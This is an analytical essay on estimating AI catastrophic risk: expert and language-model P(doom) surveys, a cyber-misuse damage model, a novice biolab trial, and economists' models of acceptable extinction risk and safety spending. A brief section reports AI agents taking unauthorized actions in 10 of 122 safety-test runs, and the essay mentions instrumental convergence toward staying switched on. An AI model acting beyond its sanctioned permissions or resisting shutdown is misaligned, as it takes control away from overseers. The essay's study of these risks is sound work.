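The clusters don't disagree on every question. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

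Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

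The evidence for this explanation is rather weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variance in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had his respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support his explanation.

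The sample may also be unusual. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. He asked people whether they agreed with statements, so his study can help explain why their probabilities differ, but it can't show how much each belief changes those probabilities.

### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that asking members of the public for odds instead of percentages changed their answers by orders of magnitude.

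On a form that asks for a percentage, someone who thinks an event is very unlikely might write 1%, because 1 is the smallest whole number above zero. On a form that asks for odds of "1 in …", the same person could just as easily write 1 in a million. The second answer is 10,000 times smaller, and so is any product calculated from it.

The lower answer isn't necessarily the better one. A person who writes 1 in a million claims far more confidence than one who writes 1%, but may have no more evidence. A sensible check is to ask the same person in both formats. If the answers differ by a factor of thousands, they reflect only a feeling that the event is unlikely and are too imprecise to multiply by anything.

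### Why agreement among language models proves little

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction question. He requested a number between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as needed, and repeated each query five times. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the standard deviation among the researchers.

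If the models were 241 independent judges, the mean of 10.2% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points. That would be an astonishing degree of precision about the future of humanity. But the formula behind this margin requires unrelated errors. If every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With n = 241 and ρ = 0.1, this gives fewer than ten. With ρ = 0.5, it gives two. The narrow spread doesn't show that ρ is low, because an error shared by all the models would shift every answer in the same direction and leave the spread unchanged.

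Language models are likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes published surveys of experts, and then shape their answers with similar methods. In 18% of the answers, the model's explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the position is unlikely to be an independent judgment. A writer who cites the researchers' survey and the language models as two sources may therefore be counting the same opinions twice.

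More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, a result that is harder to explain as an average of what people have written. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, but they may also reflect more of the literature on AI risk, or their developers may have trained them differently, and Kauk doesn't claim to know which explanation is right.

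Newer models gave more similar answers than older ones, but not higher estimates. In 88% of answers, the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of disaster, and they almost never chose malicious use. Human writers disagree about the most likely cause. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, considers misuse the larger danger.

### A cyberattack in four factors

Structured elicitation asks people narrower questions. In December 2025 researchers from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and eleven other institutions published nine models of cybercrime and sabotage in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model estimates the damage from one kind of attack:

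expected damage a year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The team first sets each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Criminals were already doing a great deal of damage, so the team needs this baseline to estimate how much AI adds. In its most detailed example, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their files, encrypt their systems and demand around $100,000.

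The team starts its count of gangs with a rough figure of 700 "affiliates", groups and individuals that rent ransomware from larger operators. It assumes that 200 of them are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of that group break in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. That leaves about ten gangs. The second 40% is one of several figures the team found. Other sources report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although some of those cases involve no encryption. Using 90% would give 21 gangs and double the baseline damage.

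The number of attempts is even less certain. The team calculates 150 a year from how much work a gang could do, 350 from known successes, and 400 from how much income a gang would need, and settles on 200. The 350 figure has a units problem. The records show roughly three to six successful attacks a year per affiliate, and the team treats this as a rate per person, then multiplies by ten for the gang. But the team's own definition counts the whole gang as one affiliate, so if the records describe gangs, the 350 should be 35.

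The table gives the baseline inputs. The low and high values are meant to enclose 90% of the probability.

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang a year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Gang gets into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Runs its own code there | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gains administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
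| Finds valuable systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreads to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathers the files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeps control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copies the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypts the systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Victim pays | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Each percentage applies only to attempts that succeeded at the previous step. The most likely values multiply to 1.9%, so 2,000 attempts produce about 38 paid ransoms a year, worth $3.8 million at $100,000 each. The model also includes what victims spend on recovery.

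There would be one paid ransom in about 80 years if every input took its low value, and about 4,300 a year if every input took its high value. Both combinations are extremely unlikely, so the team runs a Monte Carlo simulation instead of multiplying the ends of the ranges.

### From a benchmark score to more attacks

The team next estimates how AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts imagine that attackers have full access to an AI that can solve a particular task and all the easier ones, then estimate each factor. Ten factors at five levels of ability give 50 estimates, each with a range. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again.

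The experts' discussions are probably the most useful part, because they show what each estimate depends on. Better hacking benchmarks won't settle one of the disagreements, which was about whether AI would increase the number of ransomware gangs. Some experts thought it hardly would, because the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, once the largest ransomware service, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, for example. Others replied that newcomers could use old ransomware code that anyone can download, at least in countries where the police are weak.

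Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Their probability estimates were fairly close together, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs varied much more, and the variation grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

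Placing a real AI system on this scale requires another approximation. The team's best available BountyBench result was for OpenAI's o3, which found five flaws. The team ranked the flaws from 1 (easiest) to 47 (hardest), and o3's five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treats o3 as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the others. o3 actually found only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. This conversion could be quite misleading if a gang needs one particular skill to get past a difficult step.

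Because the experts had time for only one scenario, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight. They asked the model to answer as each of five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Five personas of one model are even less independent than the 241 models in Kauk's study.

### What the cyber models found

For each draw, the simulation picks an expert at random and takes all the inputs from that person's ranges, so the inputs stay linked. For the AI systems of October 2025, the expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. An AI that could solve every benchmark task raised the expected damage much further. No single factor was responsible for most of the increase across the scenarios.

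Because damage is the product of four factors, the team can use logarithms to calculate each factor's share of an increase. Suppose AI doubles the number of gangs and multiplies their chance of success by 1.5, while the other two factors stay the same. Damage then triples. The number of gangs accounts for log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the increase, and the chance of success accounts for the other 37%.

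In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated damage fell when attackers had AI. One reason was that Claude expected current tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. The other was a side effect of how it gave its ranges. For quantities, the team calculates the mean as

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

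A range from 0 to 100 with a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 23. If the range narrows to between 5 and 15 and the most likely value stays the same, the mean drops to 10. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the expected damage could fall even where its most likely value was the same.

In the ransomware scenario, both Claude and human experts estimated the input values. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 1/37 as large (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). The increases in total damage calculated from Claude's and the experts' estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten.

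The human results were also heavily skewed. The mean increase was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very bad cases accounted for much of the average. The team describes all its results as illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

These models are still a clear improvement on a survey of P(doom), because someone who disagrees with a result can find the input responsible and dispute it. Their predictions can also be tested. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly statistics show no change, the modellers need to explain the discrepancy. But a wrong forecast might not show which expert estimate was at fault, because the models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond,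 and either assumption could explain the error.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Data on harm from AI are scarce, but for biological weapons the absence of recent attacks sets an upper limit on how likely they have been. Suppose nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in 30 years. A constant yearly chance of 10% would then be hard to believe, since it would leave only a 4% chance of going 30 years without an attack. But a yearly chance of 1% or 0.01% would fit the record almost equally well, and the record can't show how much that chance will change as AI improves.

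An experiment can measure the effect of AI more directly. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the work needed to produce a virus. About half had help from mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. Among those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

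In groups of this size, these percentages mean four people compared with five. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a rough 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole sequence, but it can't rule out that AI almost tripled their chances or cut them by three quarters.

More people completed individual tasks, so the task results provide more information. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They don't extend this estimate to whole projects, but if the same multiplier applied to each task in a project that required five such tasks to succeed, the project's success rate would be multiplied by the fifth power of that multiplier.

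| Multiplier for one task | Multiplier for a chain of five tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.2 |
| 1.4 | 5 |
| 2.62 | 123 |

The uncertainty in the result has grown from a factor of 3.5 for one task to a factor of more than 500. A writer could cite a randomised trial to support either 123, which would alarm readers, or 0.2, which would reassure them.

The highest figure is also impossible for many projects, because no task can succeed more than 100% of the time. If novices succeed at each task half the time without AI, AI can at most double that rate, so their chance of completing all five tasks can rise by a factor of at most 32. A multiplier of 2.62 is possible only if the original rate is 38% or less. At 38%, a novice would have a 0.8% chance of completing five tasks without AI and would be almost certain to complete them with it. It is hard to believe that the models in the trial could help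 that much.

The direct result for the core sequence is a useful check, even though that sequence differs from the imagined chain of five. The upper end of the result's interval is 2.8, far below 123. An author should have a good reason for building an estimate from the parts when a trial has measured the whole sequence.

Even a precise multiplier would apply only to novices using models from mid-2025. It would be a poor input for trained biologists, who need less help with basic techniques, or for the much stronger models of late 2026. It would also cover only the laboratory work in an attack. A person who can do that work still has to want to hurt people, obtain the materials and avoid the police.

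### When 10 failures in 122 runs means 8%

Failure rates from safety tests need the same care. In July 2026 tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, AI agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). The agents had internet access, and the safeguards were off.

The 8.2% is a conditional probability, and most of the ten million powerful runs a year in the invented agent example don't meet its conditions. Companies usually leave the safeguards on and give their agents different work. An unsanctioned action is also a much broader category than a serious incident. An agent that looks at a website it was told to avoid has done something unsanctioned, but it may have done no harm. For both reasons, the 8.2% shouldn't be entered into the example, where it would produce 820,000 serious incidents a year instead of ten.

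A more careful calculation needs two further inputs:

serious incidents a year = powerful runs × share under conditions like those of the test × 0.082 × share of unsanctioned actions that do serious damage

The result is 0.8 incidents a year if both shares are one in 1,000 and 82 if both are one in 100, a hundredfold difference. Nobody has measured either share, and the calculation leaves out failures that happen with the safeguards on. Sampling error in the test adds much less uncertainty than these two guesses. With 10 failures in 122 runs, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 4% and 15%, a range of less than a factor of four.

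That sampling range also assumes the runs were independent. If many of the runs repeat the same few tasks, the 122 runs contain less information than single runs of 122 different tasks would, and the true rate could easily lie outside the range.

The 8.2% is a reasonable input for someone who uses agents in the same way, such as an AI company that switches off the safeguards on a new model for its own research and gives the model internet access for similar tasks. With 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action would be 1 − 0.918^20, or about 82%, so the company would have good reason to restrict the agents' access before starting.

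## Using the results to make decisions

To decide whether to restrict its agents, the company needs to know what an unsanctioned action costs as well as the 82% chance of at least one. In 20 runs it should expect 20 × 0.082, or about 1.6, unsanctioned actions. If each costs $1,000 to put right, the expected loss is about $1,600, and restrictions that cost $10,000 in lost time aren't worth having. If each costs $100,000, the expected loss is $164,000, and the same restrictions are well worth having.

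To compare the risk of human extinction with the cost of reducing it, economists need a price for lives. US government agencies value one life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones multiplies this by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, more than a year of average US income. Eliminating even a 1 in 10,000 risk would be worth $1,000 per person, so calling a probability low doesn't settle what to do about it.

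### The extinction risk a planner would accept

AI may also bring large benefits, and Jones weighed these against the danger in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes everyone 10% richer for each year it runs, but carries a hazard of extinction in each of those years. A planner who cares equally about everybody decides how long to run it. The planner should continue as long as

yearly hazard × value of a year of life < yearly growth

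Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For the average American, this value is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. With a hazard of 1%, the left side is 6 × 1% = 6%, which is less than 10%, so the planner starts. With a hazard of 2%, the left side is 12%, so the planner never starts.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them. With a hazard of 1%, the planner stops when that value reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the coefficient is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then stops only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If the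 coefficient is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%.

Jones gives results for hazards of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up". The other two rows follow from his formula.

| Extinction hazard a year | Total risk accepted, coefficient of 1 | Total risk accepted, coefficient of 2 |
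|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| 2% | none | none |

With logarithmic utility, making the AI safer makes extinction more likely, because the planner runs the AI for longer. Halving the hazard from 1% to 0.5% extends the run from 40 years to 140 and raises the total risk from 33% to 50%. Few people would accept that as advice, which is a reason to doubt logarithmic utility at such extremes.

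### Longer lives and infinite wealth

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which the AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The table shows the highest risk the planner would take.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

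With a coefficient of 2, even infinite wealth is worth little, because well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's numbers, the average American is already at 6 on a scale that ends at 7. Somebody who would otherwise stay at 6 forever should accept at most a one in seven (14%) chance of death to reach the top. Consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI, which halves the limit to 7%.

This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model rises from 100 years to 200, and the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter even for a cautious planner. Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones gives the future more weight and the coefficient is 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

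So the advice depends heavily on the coefficient, and economists don't agree on its value. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, since most estimates from individual behaviour are above 1. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, infers it from how the value of a life rises with income. In Jones's framework, a 1% rise in income should raise that value by a percentage equal to the coefficient plus one sixth. Studies find a rise of 0.5% to 1%, which puts the coefficient between about 0.3 and 0.8. That range is below even the logarithmic case and would justify still larger gambles. People's choices about small risks to themselves may be a poor guide to decisions that risk everyone's lives.

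### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI regardless, and asks how much to spend on making it safer. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That result counts only people alive today, and giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

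| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |

Every row gives at least 5% of GDP, but each changes only one input by a moderate amount, so the table makes the conclusion look sturdier than it is. Recommended spending falls to zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. With Jones's other values unchanged, this happens once the risk is below about 0.24%. In his Monte Carlo simulation, average spending is 8.1% of GDP, yet a third of the 10 million runs give zero, mostly those where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

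Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. Jones supports his estimates with a comparison to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Lashkari replies that Covid deaths were visible and the costs of responding were well defined, while the danger from AI and the nature of the investment are less clear. He also points out that all US investment in AI was only about 1% of GDP, which makes it hard to imagine what 15.8% would pay for.

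Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. Other work supports his weaker conclusion that spending should be much higher than it is. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They prefer this to an argument based on the vast number of future people, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so democratic governments can't use it.

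### A limit of 0.28%, or 16%

Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious answer than Jones. In their baseline, transformative AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year and has a risk aversion of 1.5. The planner should build it only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the limit rises to 45%, and with a risk aversion of 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. They say that only unbounded utility, meaning a risk aversion of 1 or less, can overturn their baseline result.

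Another assumption matters almost as much. They measure consumption on a scale where 1 is subsistence. Their results fit a value of about 47,000 for consumption today, which looks like an amount in dollars a year. The logarithmic case lets a reader check this, because welfare there is ln C / ρ + g / ρ², where C is consumption today, ρ the discount rate and g the growth rate. With C = 47,000, the limit is

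1 − (10.76 / 0.03 + 0.0175 / 0.03²) / (10.76 / 0.03 + 0.30 / 0.03²) = 1 − 378 / 692 = 45%

But nobody can live on a dollar a year, and treating people today as 47,000 times richer than subsistence puts them so near the ceiling of well-being that getting richer is worth almost nothing. With a risk aversion of 1.5, it implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of 6. If C is set so that a year of life is worth 6, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Bounded utility still makes the planner much more cautious than logarithmic utility, which gives a limit of 59% on the same basis, but the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe depends on the scale.

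The paper also estimates how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe, mostly with logarithmic utility. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and 25% to remove a 1% immediate risk and a further 1% risk of extinction after 50 years. These sacrifices are smaller than they sound, because consumption is growing by 30% a year. People who gave up 87.5% would be as rich as they are today in about seven years.

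Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But their figures are for how much it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely, and Growiec and Prettner don't estimate whether any amount of money could do that. Jones's model includes how effective spending is, so the best amount to spend can be zero.

### When the arithmetic favours speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary ageing and disease. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

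Suppose people have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years, a figure Bostrom uses. Someone who wants to maximise expected years of life should accept a risk of death of up to 1 − 40 / 1,400, or about 97%.

Waiting is still worthwhile if it makes the technology safer quickly enough. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay has to lower the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points to save more people than it loses. Suppose the risk is 20% today. If safety research cuts it by a fifth every year, the best choice is to wait eight years, until the risk is about 3.4%. If research cuts it by only 2% a year (from 20% to 19.6% in the first year), the best choice is to launch immediately and accept the 20% risk. As in Jones's model, the result is uncomfortable because the planner takes the largest risk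 when safety research is going badly.

Bostrom's models also include discounting and quality of life. For many settings, the best strategy is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth", in the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026)). That order makes sense if researchers learn most about safety once they have the finished system to test.

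Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A more specific objection is that expected years of life don't distinguish between a 97% chance that everybody dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Anyone who accepts the first on that basis must also accept the second, provided the survivors get their 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would accept the second. Jones acknowledges the same problem in his own model. His limits are too high for the many people who think extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

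In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted online, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he set aside the question of what timing would be best for humanity's long-term survival. A reply in the *Optimal timing for superintelligence* discussion on LessWrong defends studying one part of ethics at a time, since that part may belong in a more plausible whole. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a government has to consider all the parts together when it acts.

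### Allowing for a faulty model

All these recommendations assume that the calculation behind them is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), show how to allow for the chance that it isn't:

risk = P(model sound) × risk if sound + P(model faulty) × risk if faulty

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is faulty, in which case the risk is 1%. The corrected risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 100 in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the calculation is faulty. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a billion would therefore hardly change the total, but having another team check it for mistakes might change the total much more.

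The correction can also lower an alarming result. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, but there is an 80% chance that the model is worthless, and our estimate without it would be 1%. The corrected risk is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 11%, which is still high enough to justify a great deal of spending in Jones's model. If our estimate without the model were 10% instead of 1%, the corrected risk would be 18%.

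Such mistakes do happen. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, which builds on Jones's first model, now carries a notice that its results on how long to pause AI came from faulty code, and that pauses are worthwhile in some cases where the original results showed they weren't.

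The correction requires two more guesses, the chance that the model is worthless and the fallback probability to use if it is, and an author can choose both to suit the conclusion. Readers who doubt the result can still see what they would have to believe to disagree. To lower the 50% to 2% with a fallback of 1%, for instance, they would have to be about 98% sure that the model is worthless.

Lashkari suggests another response to doubt, which is to choose the action with the best result under the worst plausible probability. Under this rule, a planner in Jones's first model who can't rule out a 2% hazard would never start the AI, even if 1% seemed more likely. The rule avoids averaging numbers nobody trusts, but it lets one person determine the decision by proposing the most pessimistic value that others can't rule out.

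### The charge of false precision

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this use of numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate a probability by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. They argue that AI extinction has neither past cases nor a tested theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement, which is too weak a basis for restricting what people may do. In their view, a government should give its citizens reasons that people with different opinions could accept.

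They also doubt that a good record on other questions helps, because ordinary scoring barely tests forecasts of rare events. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.01%, and a forecaster says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, this hundredfold exaggeration worsens the score by 0.0001. Saying 60% instead of 61% about something that does happen worsens it by 0.0079, 79 times as much. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still be wildly wrong about small risks.

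The economist Robert Pindyck made a similar complaint about climate economics in *Climate Change Policy* (2013). Economists use large models to estimate the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, and published estimates range from about $10 to more than $200. Much of that range comes from the discount rate, which the modeller chooses. Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth $249,000 today at 1.4% a year and $7,600 at 5%. Pindyck adds that the formulas linking temperature to economic loss have almost no basis in theory or data, that the models are of no use for assessing catastrophes, and that their precision is illusory.

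His criticism applies fairly directly to the models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner. Jones's assumptions are easy to find and change, which is an advantage of a small model over a large one. But a reader who sees only "15.8% of GDP" learns nothing about those assumptions.

Experiments suggest that even an accurate number can distort a choice. Linda Chang and colleagues, in *Does counting change what counts?* (2024), ran 21 experiments in which people chose between two options, each better in one respect. For example, one employee might be more likely to earn promotion and the other more likely to stay with the company. The researchers randomly chose which quality to express in numbers and which to describe in words or pictures. People were more likely to choose an option when its advantage was expressed in numbers. This happened in hiring tasks with real money at stake and in donations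 to charity. The researchers attribute the effect to numbers being easier to compare.

None of the experiments tested invented probabilities of extinction, so they can't show how strongly one would sway a minister. They do suggest that the effect could go either way. A report that puts the extinction risk at 5% and describes the benefits of AI as "considerable" would probably make readers more cautious, while one that forecasts 10% growth and mentions "some risk" would probably make them less cautious. The obvious remedy is to give numbers for both the risks and the benefits, or for neither.

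### The case for made-up numbers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends rough numbers in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), using a well-known problem about breast cancer. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't, a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, though most doctors guess about 80%.

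Suppose a doctor can't remember the 1% and makes up a number. If she guesses 3%, the formula gives 20%. Even a guess of 10%, ten times too high, gives 48%. Both are closer to the truth than the intuitive answer, so Alexander concludes that an invented number in a sound formula can be better than no number at all.

The example is convincing, but the doctor has advantages that someone estimating AI risk lacks. Her formula is certainly right, and two of her three inputs come from studies of real patients. In an AI calculation, the formula and all the inputs may be guesses. Alexander's argument works best when people's intuitions about the parts are better than their intuitions about the whole, and it is hard to know whether that is true of AI risk.

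Epstein's point about hidden assumptions also applies to decisions. Suppose a regulator could block an AI system at a cost of $1 billion, and the only danger is an accident that would cost $1 trillion. If the regulator weighs costs against benefits and allows the system, it is acting as though the chance of an accident were below 1 in 1,000. Writing down this break-even value lets others question whether the chance is really that low. Officials often follow rules instead, such as allowing whatever nobody has shown to be dangerous, so their decisions may not imply a probability. But somebody had to choose that rule, and it works badly if the first accident leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

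Avoiding numbers also has a practical drawback. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them as one quantity minus another. They call this "conceptual shorthand" because the two have no common unit. They add that a growing gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may still have some margin. That is honest, but a government can't use it to decide whether to spend 0.1% of GDP or 10%.

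A model can also show when people disagree about values rather than about AI. In Jones's model, two advisers could agree on every fact about AI, including a yearly hazard of 1%, and still disagree about whether to continue with it, because one would accept a total extinction risk of 33% and the other only 4%. They would differ only in how much they value becoming very rich, so more research on AI safety wouldn't settle their disagreement.

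### What both sides accept

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address AI risk through policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Better defences against cyberattacks are an example. Pindyck accepts rough, openly subjective estimates of how likely and how costly a climate catastrophe might be, but he objects to elaborate models that make such guesses look like science.

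People who quote these numbers often claim more for them than their defenders do. Jones writes that his first paper is meant to show how the answer about shutting down AI varies with the assumptions, not to give a sharp answer. Both sides can therefore accept a calculation that compares policies, shows which assumption would reverse the choice, or tests whether a measure is worthwhile at a P(doom) of both 0.1% and 10%. Neither side has much reason to defend a law that rests on a single estimate of P(doom).

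They still disagree about measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is high, such as a long pause in AI development. A pause would delay medicines and higher incomes for little benefit if the danger is tiny, but going ahead could kill everyone if it is large, so neither choice is good across the whole range of risk estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor would demand stronger evidence before a government restricts AI on this scale, while someone persuaded by Growiec and Prettner would demand stronger evidence of safety before a company goes ahead.
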